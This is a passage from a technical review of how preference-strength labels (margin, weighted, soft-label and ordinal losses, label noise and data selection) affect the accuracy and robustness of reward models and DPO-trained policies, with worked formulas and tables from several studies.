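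In full-scale training on the real prices, the price-based method and DPO produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1% of the time). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The price-based method achieved this gain by doing worse on style, where it produced the preferred response 55.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for DPO. The method should make this tradeoff if the prices are right.

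The prices were hypothetical, so they may differ from what annotators would really pay. If an annotator doubles every price, dividing that annotator's prices by their standard deviation removes the error. But if annotators overstate prices only for certain kinds of improvement, such as safety, the error stays in the data and the model learns it as a stronger preference. The adjustment also gives all annotators the same spread of prices, so it erases any real difference in how much they care.

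## Does training on strength labels make reward models better or more fragile?

Few developers have prices like the ones Whitfill and Slocum collected. Those who record preference strength usually have grades, such as "slightly better" and "much better", and commonly use them to change the training loss for each pair. Several such losses have raised accuracy by a point or two in some tests. But they differ greatly in how far they push scores apart, and wide gaps can make a reward model's other predictions sensitive to small changes.

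### Four losses

Let d be the score gap in favour of the response the annotator chose. The Bradley-Terry probability of that choice is σ(d), so the plain loss is −log σ(d).

The margin loss subtracts a margin m from the gap first, so a pair with a stronger grade needs a wider gap to reach the same loss:

−log σ(d − m)

In an example from Lambert, the margin is the difference between two ratings, 5 − 2 = 3. The weighted loss leaves the gap alone and multiplies the pair's loss by the grade, much as if the pair appeared m times in the data:

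−m log σ(d)

A soft label turns the grade into a target probability, q. Afsharrad and colleagues mention targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades:

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

With these three losses, the developer chooses the numbers by hand. Ordinal regression, which Afsharrad and colleagues used for the graded model described earlier, learns its thresholds from the data. If a grade's interval runs from t₁ to t₂, the loss is

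−log(σ(d − t₁) − σ(d − t₂))

Suppose the reward model currently scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and the annotator called the chosen response "much better". The margin or weight is 3, and the soft target is 0.95. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen the gap in scores, both now and after the gap has grown.

| Loss | Push at a gap of 1 | At 3 | At 5 | Gap where the push stops |
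|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 | None |
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | None |
| Weighted | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.02 | None |
| Soft label | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 2.9 |

The margin and weighted losses push the two responses' scores apart with similar force when the gap between them is 1, but at a gap of 5 the margin loss pushes about six times as hard. Only the soft-label loss stops pushing at a finite gap. Above 2.9, it pulls the scores back together.

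In ordinal regression, the loss for "slightly better" is lowest when the reward difference d is in the middle of that grade's interval. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as d grows. It simplifies to −log σ(d − t₁), the margin loss with a learned margin.

### What the losses do when annotators disagree

When annotators disagree, each of these losses is minimized at a finite gap. Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer one kind of response, and all ten call their own choice "much better". The table gives the gap that minimizes each loss, and the most that the resulting probability can amplify another prediction. These figures are a new calculation from the formulas.

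| Loss | Resting gap | Predicted probability | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| Margin of 3 | 5.1 | 0.994 | 41 |
| Weight of 3 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 2.1 |

The margin loss turns a 90% preference into a prediction of 99.4%. The effect is larger when annotators are almost evenly split. If six in ten prefer one response and all ten feel strongly, the plain loss gives a reward gap of 0.41, while the margin loss gives a gap of 2.3, which corresponds to a prediction of 91%.

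The weighted loss doesn't distort the probability here, because every vote has the same weight. It does if the two sides report different strengths of preference. If the nine say "much better" and the dissenter says "slightly better", their votes count 27 to 1 and the score gap settles at 3.3. A developer may want that, but the gap then reflects both how many people prefer a response and how strongly they prefer it.

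### Why Meta adopted a margin and then dropped it

Meta used a margin loss for the helpfulness reward model behind its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators graded their chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). For these grades, Meta tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

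| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Large margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the most clearly separated pairs and lowered it slightly on the closest ones. Average accuracy rose by half a point at most. A change that small could be chance, since each setting has only one figure and no error bars. Meta considered accuracy on clearly different responses most important for improving its chat model, so it found a small loss on close pairs acceptable.

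The margin also changed the distribution of test scores, which split into a high group and a low group. Larger margins made the split more pronounced. *Llama 2* warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a shift and called for more work on calibrating the scores.

The resting gaps above suggest how this happens, since a margin turns even a modest majority into a wide gap. Wide gaps also bring the model closer to the conditions in which Xu and Kankanhalli's amplification is large. But the histograms may exaggerate the split. The example scores in *Llama 2* lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that Meta passed the raw scores through a logistic function. That function would push widely spread raw scores into two clusters, near 0 and 1, even if they originally formed a single broad hump.

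Meta also checked its final reward models against human ratings of single responses, with three annotators rating each response on a seven-point scale. The models' average scores tracked the ratings well, which suggests that the scores generally move in the right direction. But an average can rise smoothly even when individual scores are extreme.

A year later, Meta removed the margin because its benefits had diminished as the amount of preference data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta did not give fragile scores as the reason.

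More data could make a margin redundant because the model trains on more similar pairs and can learn from their agreement that a preference is strong. For Llama 3, the margin may also have become redundant because Meta trained only on pairs from the top two grades. The margin was originally meant to separate strong preferences from slight ones, and this training data no longer included the slight ones.

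*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) gives some evidence that margins add little where gaps are already wide. It estimated preference strength from reward models' scores instead of annotators' grades. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, a margin alone brought only minor gains. The training loss on these pairs fell quickly while the loss on new data rose, a sign of overfitting. Soft labels slowed this, and combining them with a margin worked especially well.

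### Margins that depend on the model's own scores

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes setting the margin from the scores of the reward model being trained, and reports better accuracy without human strength labels. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, describe this margin as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses in the current training batch.

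If so, the method removes what normally slows the growth of the gaps. A pair with an average gap always has d − m = 0, so it gets a push of 0.5 however wide the gaps have become.

Chittepu and colleagues had a related problem with their method, which uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. They take the model's reward gap on the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. At first the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. They fixed this by capping the margin and calculating it from a slowly changing copy of the model.

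### Margin against weight on the same data

Wang and colleagues introduced the weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and compared it with the plain and margin losses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each loss on the same pairs, using 1, 2 and 3 as the margin or weight for the three grades of preference strength. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the weighted loss scored 92.7.

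Most of the weighted loss's advantage over the plain loss came from two of the benchmark's four categories. The weighted loss scored 3.2 points higher on hard chat questions, where the model has to tell a good response from a great one, and 2.7 points higher on safety, but 1.9 points lower on reasoning. The gain on hard chat questions is surprising because the weighted loss puts less emphasis on small differences.

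Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. This model scored 93.0. Training it further with the plain, margin and weighted losses gave scores of 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, so only the weighted loss improved on it.

Extrapolating the weight changes from the final stage of training raised the best result to 94.1. NVIDIA released this version as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. On hh-rlhf, its predictions of 0.90 or more matched the annotator's choice only 69% of the time. A reward model can therefore be highly accurate on a benchmark and still be severely overconfident about other people's judgements. The weighted loss isn't necessarily the cause, since the extrapolation may also have widened the gaps between rewards.

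Chittepu and colleagues compared the same losses in DPO, with six random seeds for each. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models, not people, scored the responses. They used the difference between two responses' scores as the margin or weight. The table shows accuracy on test pairs and how often a larger reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than the plain DPO model's.

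| DPO loss | Accuracy, all pairs | Win rate, all pairs | Accuracy, 5,000 pairs | Win rate, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weighted by scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 50.7% |

The weighted loss ranked responses at least as accurately as the margin loss. With only 5,000 training pairs, it was clearly more accurate, and the margin loss was less accurate than plain DPO. However, models trained with the margin loss produced clearly better responses.

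Part of the margin's advantage probably doesn't come from information about strength, because using a margin of 1 on every pair also raised the win rate. In DPO, any margin makes training more forceful, since the policy must move further from its starting model to produce a wider gap. Lowering the KL penalty might have some of the same effect.

Higher test accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned from strength. One version of Chittepu and colleagues' method compared every training pair with two weaker ones and reached 80.0% accuracy, about eight points above any of the losses in the table. But when they replaced its strength comparisons with random ones, its accuracy rose slightly, so the gain seems to have come from how they sampled the pairs. A second version, which compared randomly chosen pairs, had ordinary accuracy (71.1%) but the highest win rate (62.4%), and that win rate fell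 when the comparisons were uninformative.

### Rankings that change with the model and the benchmark

Afsharrad and colleagues tested the margin, weighted, soft-label and ordinal losses with three base models and two datasets. Each table cell gives the average RewardBench score, then the RM-Bench score. The ordinal column shows their main version, which uses the same thresholds whichever response wins.

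| Dataset and base model | Margin | Weighted | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 / 65.7 | 75.7 / 62.1 | 72.2 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 / 60.7 | 80.0 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 53.5 | 77.9 / 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 60.5 | 80.7 / 62.7 | 76.8 / 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 80.5 / 67.1 | 80.7 / 67.6 |
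| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 / 62.0 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 69.9 / 58.3 | 74.9 / 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 61.5 |

The weighted loss scores higher than the margin loss in five of the six rows on RewardBench, but the margin loss scores higher in four of the six on RM-Bench. In half of the rows, which of the two trained models scores higher depends on the benchmark. With Llama and HelpSteer2, the combination closest to Wang and colleagues' experiment, the margin loss scores higher on both benchmarks. This Llama model has eight billion parameters instead of the 70 billion in their experiment, which may affect the result.

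The ordinal loss scores highest of the four losses in seven of the twelve comparisons, more than any other, though it ties for last in the Zephyr and HelpSteer2 comparison on RewardBench. Among the three hand-set losses, soft labels come last in eight comparisons and first in three. Soft labels are the only loss here that limits the gap for every grade, so these results are weak evidence for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Xu and Kankanhalli proposed. Soft labels might score higher with better-chosen targets.

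All these results come from a single random seed. The table also leaves out results for the plain loss, so it can't show whether using the grades helped.

### Did the ordinal model make better judgements or use a smaller scale?

In the RewardBench error analysis described earlier, the model trained with the plain loss made 433 errors with an average score gap of 3.83, while the ordinal model made 282 with an average gap of 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model is better calibrated, because when it still prefers the wrong response, the two scores are close.

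A smaller score scale could explain the entire fall in the gap. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error gap to 0.50 without correcting any errors. It would also reduce its largest error gap from about 20 to 2.6, close to the ordinal model's largest of about 2.5. After this rescaling, the two models' errors look similar in both average and maximum size. Testing this explanation requires the average gap on pairs that each model ranked correctly, which is missing. If those gaps shrank just as much, the ordinal model's error gaps are no smaller relative to its correct ones than the plain model's are.

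The scale of the scores may differ partly because the models trained for eight passes through the data instead of the usual one. Extra passes can widen the gaps between a plain model's scores. In the ordinal model, the penalty on the thresholds limited this growth and kept typical scores between about −2 and 2 in runs on HelpSteer3. A smaller scale is useful if it brings predicted probabilities closer to real ones, but a developer can also get it by dividing a finished model's scores by a constant.

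Scale can't explain the drop in errors, but extra data might explain part of it. The training set of 8,677 pairs matches the size of HelpSteer2 before the removal of pairs with an average grade of 0. The ordinal loss can treat these pairs as ties, whereas the plain loss needs a winner. The count of 282 errors is also hard to reconcile with the main results, because the ordinal model's category scores imply at least about 400 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. The error analysis probably used a different version of the model.

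The ordinal model learned something about preference strength. On held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to margin, weighted and soft-label models that were already trained, the best reached only 16.1% and 48.7%. They take this as evidence that a model has to learn its thresholds and scores together.

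Those baselines are too weak to support that conclusion. About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have an average grade of 0, and another 33% have a grade of 1 or −1. Predicting a tie every time would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one grade for about 55%, which beats all three baselines. The fitting procedure may have failed to find good thresholds.

### Finer ratings with an ordinary loss

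Collecting strength labels can help even when the training loss ignores strength. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate single responses on a five-point scale. They also converted the toxicity ratings to three-point and two-point scales, and used each version to train seven language models with DPO.

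Relative to the untrained models, toxicity scores fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a binary one. The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than the binary scale, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity, and its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

Standard DPO ignores preference strength, so the finer scale probably helped by separating responses that a binary scale would rate the same, which gives DPO more pairs with a winner. The binary version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data. The result supports collecting graded ratings, but it is little evidence for or against training a reward model to put wider gaps between its scores when preferences are stronger.

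### Little direct evidence on robustness

Strength labels can improve accuracy, usually by a few percentage points at most, but no loss function is consistently best. Much less is known about robustness, because most of these experiments measured only how many pairs in a fixed test set the model ranked correctly.

RM-Bench's hard pairs come closest to a test of robustness, because the worse response in each pair has the more polished style. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments, none of the losses reliably stopped models from favouring style over substance on these pairs. Of the 36 models in the full results, which include two other ordinal versions, 34 ranked fewer than half of the hard pairs correctly. The margin loss did better than the weighted loss in three of the six combinations and worse in the other three.

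Afsharrad and colleagues also tested robustness to wrong labels, but only for the ordinal loss. In one test, they moved grades up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench score was 84.6, compared with 84.3 with clean labels. This error is mild because moving a grade by one level can create or remove a tie but cannot reverse a preference.

A harsher test replaced some labels with random ones. The score fell to 80.4 with 25% random labels, 75.7 with 50% and 53.2 with 100%. Guessing would score about 50. A random label on a seven-level scale reverses the true preference only three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of them.

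The other losses might respond quite differently to such errors. Suppose the reward model correctly scores one response 3 higher than another, but an annotator mistakenly labels the other one "much better". The plain loss then pushes the gap the wrong way with a strength of 0.95, the soft label with 0.90, the margin loss with 1.00 and the weighted loss with 2.86. Under the weighted loss, a few careless "much better" labels could therefore outweigh several correct "slightly better" ones.

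The noise tests also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Shifting 75% of the labels gave a RewardBench score of 80.8, but shifting all of them gave 84.6. More noise is unlikely to have helped, so single training runs can probably differ by about four points by chance. Many of the differences between losses in the main comparison are no larger than that.

None of these studies measured the sensitivity that Xu and Kankanhalli describe, for example by training models with each loss several times on slightly different data and comparing their predictions on unlabelled pairs. The argument that margins make a reward model more sensitive therefore relies on the formulas and on Llama 2's split scores.

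## Are strongly preferred pairs better or worse training data?

Developers who select training pairs by preference strength usually keep the strong ones. Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model only on pairs from its top two grades, and NVIDIA dropped HelpSteer2 pairs whose average grade was 0. A label on a strong pair can be very reliable about which response is better and still leave the size of the score gap almost undetermined. This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between the developers' practice and the theory of Xu and Kankanhalli, in which strong preferences make other predictions fragile.

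### Ten reward models score each pair

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* describes a way to estimate preference strength without asking annotators for it. The researchers trained ten reward models on the hh-rlhf comparisons, each with the data in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score under each model, then averaged the ten differences.

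In one pair, with an average gap of 9.16, a user asked for the home address of the singer Demi Lovato, and the annotator preferred a refusal to a reply that gave an address. In another, with an average gap of 0.003, both responses to a request for a running routine were short questions back to the user. In a third, with an average gap of −5.86, the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative average gap, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

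To check the labels, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by average gap into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of those in the group with the lowest gaps.

They also split the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone.

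| Place in the ranking | Average gap | Accuracy after training on these pairs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below 0 | Worse than guessing |
| 20% to 40% | Around 0 | About the same as guessing |
| 40% to 90% | Above 0 | Clearly better than guessing |
| Highest 10% | Largest | Good, but not the best |

Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths and retraining improved accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the annotators made mistakes. A flipped label in this group matches the ten models' ranking, so training on it teaches the new model what the majority prefers, whether the annotator made a mistake or had unusual taste. The low agreement with GPT-4 is better evidence of mistakes, because GPT-4 was not used to train the ten models.

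The top group also looks reliable partly because of how the measure is defined. If an annotator mislabels a pair in which one response is much better, the pair's average gap is large and negative, so it ranks at the bottom instead of the top. But a filter based on annotators' own grades would keep such a pair if the annotator clicked the wrong response and called it "much better".

### Where the disputed labels are

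In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied which pairs in the same dataset a reward model fails to learn. They compared a small OpenAssistant reward model that had not trained on hh-rlhf with a later version that had. The later version still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the 160,800 pairs, a failure they call alignment resistance.

They then had GPT-4 Turbo mark every response for 19 features, and used its marks for helpfulness and harmlessness to work out which response it favoured. The agreement rates below must leave out pairs in which it favoured neither, since those make up 73% of the data.

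| Reward model's ranking | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong before, right after | 26% | 74% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8% | 47% |
| Wrong before and after | 18% | 34% |

On the pairs that the reward model never learned, GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the reward model rather than the annotator. Revel and colleagues also inspected pairs by hand and found many in which the two responses were hard to tell apart. The reward model gave the two responses very similar scores. They conclude that noise in the dataset partly explains why the model failed to learn these pairs, but they can't rule out that the model is too weak to detect real differences.

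The models in the ten-model study were about 16 times larger and still ranked about a quarter of the same dataset's pairs against the labels, so model weakness is less likely to explain all of the disagreement.

Together, the two studies suggest that many disputed labels belong to near-ties, where either choice is defensible, while others belong to pairs with a clear difference where the worse response was marked as preferred, such as the study-advice pair. The claim that errors cluster in ambiguous pairs describes only the near-ties.

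### What one wrong label does to a strong pair

The loss gradient with respect to the reward gap has magnitude 1 − p for a correct label and p for a flipped one. The flipped label's gradient is therefore p/(1 − p) times as large, which equals e^d at a reward gap of d.

| Score gap | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
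| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 148 |

At a gap of 5, one flipped label therefore cancels about 148 correct ones. A flipped label on a strongly preferred pair pushes at most twice as hard as one on an evenly matched pair, where any label pushes with a strength of 0.5. But it does more lasting damage, because the correct labels on similar pairs push only weakly in the opposite direction.

The change to the model's weights also depends on how much the two responses differ. A reward model's final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the network's internal state, so the change to that layer's weights is the push multiplied by the difference between the two internal states. A refusal and a home address will usually produce more different internal states than two short questions about running, so the same push changes the weights more for the first pair. Because strong pairs often contain very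 different responses, a wrong label on one can matter more than the factor of two suggests.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mislabelled pair in a widely used dataset whose labels came from a reward model instead of people. The reward model scored the incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the implicit score of the language model due to train on the pair was 5.5 points higher for the correct answer. A filter that kept the pairs with the largest gaps in the reward model's scores would have kept this one, and training would have pushed the language model toward the incorrect answer with nearly full force.

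A few wrong labels also limit the gap, just as real disagreement does. Suppose everyone prefers the same response in some group of similar pairs, but 5% of the labels are flipped by accident. The gap that best fits those labels is 2.9. It rises to 4.6 if 1% are flipped and to 6.9 if 0.1% are.

### Clean labels can make the scores more extreme

When the researchers in the ten-model study flipped the labels on the lowest tenth of pairs by preference strength, the reward model's predicted probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 after about 5,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 on the original data. They regard the faster convergence as a benefit, since the model no longer had to fit contradictory labels. But correcting the labels also brought the model sooner to the extreme predictions that Xu and Kankanhalli warn about.

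*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* attributes the overfitting on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences to surface patterns. If one response is obviously terrible, a reward model can use a crude cue to pick the other without learning what makes an answer good. Soft labels, which slowed the overfitting, keep the loss from vanishing, so the model keeps learning after it finds the cue.

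The ten models also disagreed most about the size of the gap at the two ends of the ranking. Their gaps had a standard deviation of 0.99 on the home-address pair and 0.22 on the running pair. A difference of 0.99 can't change the winner when the average gap is 9.16, but it would raise a 50% prediction to 73%. The disagreement affects other predictions only if they involve a response whose score varied. If the models disagreed only about the reply with the address, predictions comparing the refusal with other responses would stay the same. The spread also underestimates the uncertainty, because all ten models were trained on the same labels.

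A rough calculation shows that training can produce a far larger reward gap than a label supports, even when the label is right 19 times in 20. If GPT-4's 95.6% agreement were the true probability that people would choose the preferred response in the strongest pairs, the odds would be 22 to 1 and the correct gap would be 3.1. The home-address pair has a gap of 9.16, which implies odds of about 9,500 to 1. The calculation is rough because GPT-4's agreement is only a stand-in for the share of people who would choose a response, and the top group may include milder pairs than this one.

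*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains the two opposing effects for scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. Random errors in the labels offset part of the real signal, so the fitted weights shrink towards zero. Selecting pairs with large measured gaps pushes the weights away from zero, which the paper calls parameter inflation. A large gap makes an error less likely to reverse the label. But a measured gap is the true gap plus an error, and pairs with large measured gaps tend to be those with positive errors. If true gaps and errors had the same spread and both averaged zero, pairs with a measured gap of 4 would have an average true gap of only 2.

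Deng and colleagues treat inflation as a remedy for shrinkage, but the two don't necessarily cancel exactly, because the amount of inflation depends on how strict the filter is. They add that developers still need regularisation or early stopping to keep the weights from growing without limit. Developers who filter for strong pairs therefore also need to limit the score scale.

### Which pairs should a developer keep?

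Several studies from 2025 trained language models on part of a preference dataset and got better results than with all of it. They used different measures to choose the pairs.

| Study | Measure | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Loss under DPO models that trained on other pairs | The half with the lowest loss |
| Deng and colleagues | Score gaps from a reward model and a small DPO model | The tenth with large gaps on both |
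| Huang and colleagues | Reward model's gap minus the policy's own gap, ignoring signs | The top 40% |

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) call a pair difficult if models not trained on it give it a high loss. They trained six DPO models on random halves of the data and used each to score the half it had not seen. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama model.

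The loss on a pair falls as the model scores the response labelled better further above the other, so this ranking is close to the one from the ten-model study. The two studies differ on what is wrong with the lowest-ranked pairs. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% and saw no improvement. They conclude that most of these pairs are labelled correctly, but that the differences between the responses are too subtle for the model to learn.

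Differences in the experiments could explain much of this. In the ten-model study, flipping labels helped for the lowest 20% of pairs, but a reward model learned almost nothing from the next 20%, so flipping those would probably have done little good. Gao and colleagues flipped both groups at once. They also used a small dataset known for clean labels, whereas hh-rlhf is notoriously noisy, with Anthropic's researchers agreeing with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time. Finally, they measured the quality of a trained policy, not the accuracy of a reward model.

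Some evidence supports their explanation. Across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. If the difficult pairs were just mislabelled, a larger model should not benefit from them more than a smaller one. Keeping only the easiest pairs gave worse results, which fits the finding that the top tenth was not the best tenth to train on.

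Gao and colleagues report that their selected data produced a DPO model with higher accuracy and wider score gaps on test pairs, and they suggest that this makes the model more robust. The higher accuracy is a real gain, but wider gaps are not evidence of robustness. Under Xu and Kankanhalli's theory, they are a reason to check whether the model is less robust.

Deng and colleagues keep pairs with large gaps in implicit score and Huang and colleagues prefer small ones, but the gaps measure different things, so the two studies need not contradict each other. Deng and colleagues first train a small model with DPO on a sample of the data and use its gaps to check whether the labels are right. Huang and colleagues use the policy that is about to be trained, so a large gap in favour of the label means that the policy has little left to learn from the pair.

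Deng and colleagues' method turns each gap into a probability that the label is correct, then combines the probabilities by multiplying their odds. If both sources give 0.9, the combined probability is 0.988. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, and the pair ranks lower. Using both sources helps because their gaps were only weakly correlated. Models trained on a tenth of UltraFeedback selected this way scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on the full dataset.

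Huang and colleagues subtract the size of the policy's gap from the size of the reward model's gap. In the example with the incorrect answer, the result is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the filter skips the badly labelled pair. It would also skip a pair on which the policy favoured the right answer by 5.5. The filter doesn't distinguish a suspect label from a preference the policy has already learned, but both are good reasons to skip a pair. On AlpacaEval 2, training on the selected 40% beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 points for a Gemma model.

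The useful pairs in these studies have a label that is probably right and show a difference that the model has not yet learned. Strongly preferred pairs are more likely to be labeled correctly, but they can be less useful because the model has often already learned the obvious preferences.

A developer can also keep every pair but vary how much each one influences training. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, set a larger target margin for pairs with a wide gap between the two responses and a smaller one for ambiguous pairs. Their method improved benchmark results by an average of 4.4%. They argue that it works like applying more label smoothing to ambiguous pairs, which would be the opposite of the advice to soften the labels on the strongest pairs.

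Their formula doesn't establish that equivalence, because it matches the values of the two losses but not their gradients. It also gives a negative amount of smoothing to a clearly ranked pair whose margin has been lowered. The intuition is still sound, since a smaller margin does reduce how strongly training pushes the two rewards apart. The two pieces of advice also address different risks. Softening protects against a wrong label when the pair is ambiguous, and against an exaggerated gap when the preference is strong.

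All these selection experiments measured the quality of the policies' responses, and most used labels from reward models or other language models. None tested whether training on the selected pairs made predictions about other pairs more sensitive.

### Comparing preferences with one another

The method of Chittepu and colleagues, called DPO-PoP (for "preference over preference"), learns strength from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. Its training loss is

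−log σ(dₛ − m)

Here dₛ is the implicit score gap on the stronger pair. The margin m is the gap on the weaker pair, limited to between 0 and 10. Training treats m as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Each comparison therefore updates the model on the stronger pair only.

This makes the choice of comparisons important. Iterative sampling uses every training pair twice as the stronger one, each time against a weaker pair. Random sampling draws any two pairs from the dataset, so a strong pair is more often the stronger of the two and supplies more updates. By a new calculation, the strongest tenth of pairs would supply 19% of the updates and the weakest tenth only 1%. Under iterative sampling, each tenth supplies 10%.

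The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3b. The last two columns show how well the model's score gaps track the differences between UltraFeedback's scores. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the gaps, while linear correlation also depends on their relative sizes.

| Training | Test accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 0.30 | 0.29 |
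| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Iterative sampling, which gives weak pairs far more weight than random sampling does, was by far the best at picking the preferred response but the worst at estimating the size of the gap between responses. It gained accuracy on weak pairs and lost accuracy on strong ones. Random sampling was no more accurate than plain DPO, but it was the best at estimating the size of the gap and produced the best responses. A model can therefore get better at picking the preferred response while getting worse at estimating the gap, and test accuracy measures only the former.

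Chittepu and colleagues suggest that iterative sampling overfits noisy, weak preferences. The method's accuracy did not depend on informative strength labels, but its correlations and win rate fell when the labels were random.

The source of that accuracy is still unclear. Chittepu and colleagues point to the large number of comparisons among weak pairs, but plain DPO also uses every pair equally often and reached only 71.2%. Extra training steps don't explain the higher accuracy either, since a second pass through the data lowered plain DPO's accuracy to 68.4%.

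Chittepu and colleagues also offer a theoretical bound on errors, which they present only as intuition. In this bound, a pair with margin m adds 1/m² to a penalty term, so a pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much as 100 pairs with a margin of 1. This penalty would favour random sampling, but larger margins also raise the training loss in the same bound, and DPO-PoP breaks several of the bound's assumptions.

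The advantage of favouring strong pairs may depend on how much data there is. With 7,500 preferences and four comparisons for each, both sampling schemes reached a win rate of 77%. It is also unclear how much the comparisons improve on ordinary margins. On the full dataset, a margin taken directly from UltraFeedback's scores had a win rate of 61.3%, within the margin of error of random sampling's 62.4%.

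The comparisons helped more when GPT-4.1 made them. With 5,000 training preferences, the model trained using random sampling had a win rate of 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for the one trained using the score-based margin, even though GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the scores only 75.4% of the time. People might find such comparisons easier than grading on a scale, but Chittepu and colleagues have not yet tested them with human annotators.

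## What do strong preferences do to the model trained on the rewards?

A policy can exaggerate people's preferences even if every label is correct and the reward model predicts every choice probability exactly. Policy training divides each score gap by τ, the weight of the KL penalty, so a small τ turns modest gaps into extreme odds. Strong preferences add a separate problem, because the Bradley-Terry model can represent a unanimous preference only with an infinite score gap.

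### From a majority to a near-certainty

The ideal policy weights each response's starting probability by e^(score/τ). Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* by dividing the training objective by τ and rewriting it as a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy and the ideal one. The objective is highest when the two policies are identical, because the divergence is then zero, its minimum.

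If the reward model matches people's choices, e raised to the score gap equals the human odds, p/(1 − p). The policy's odds of producing A instead of B are then

starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

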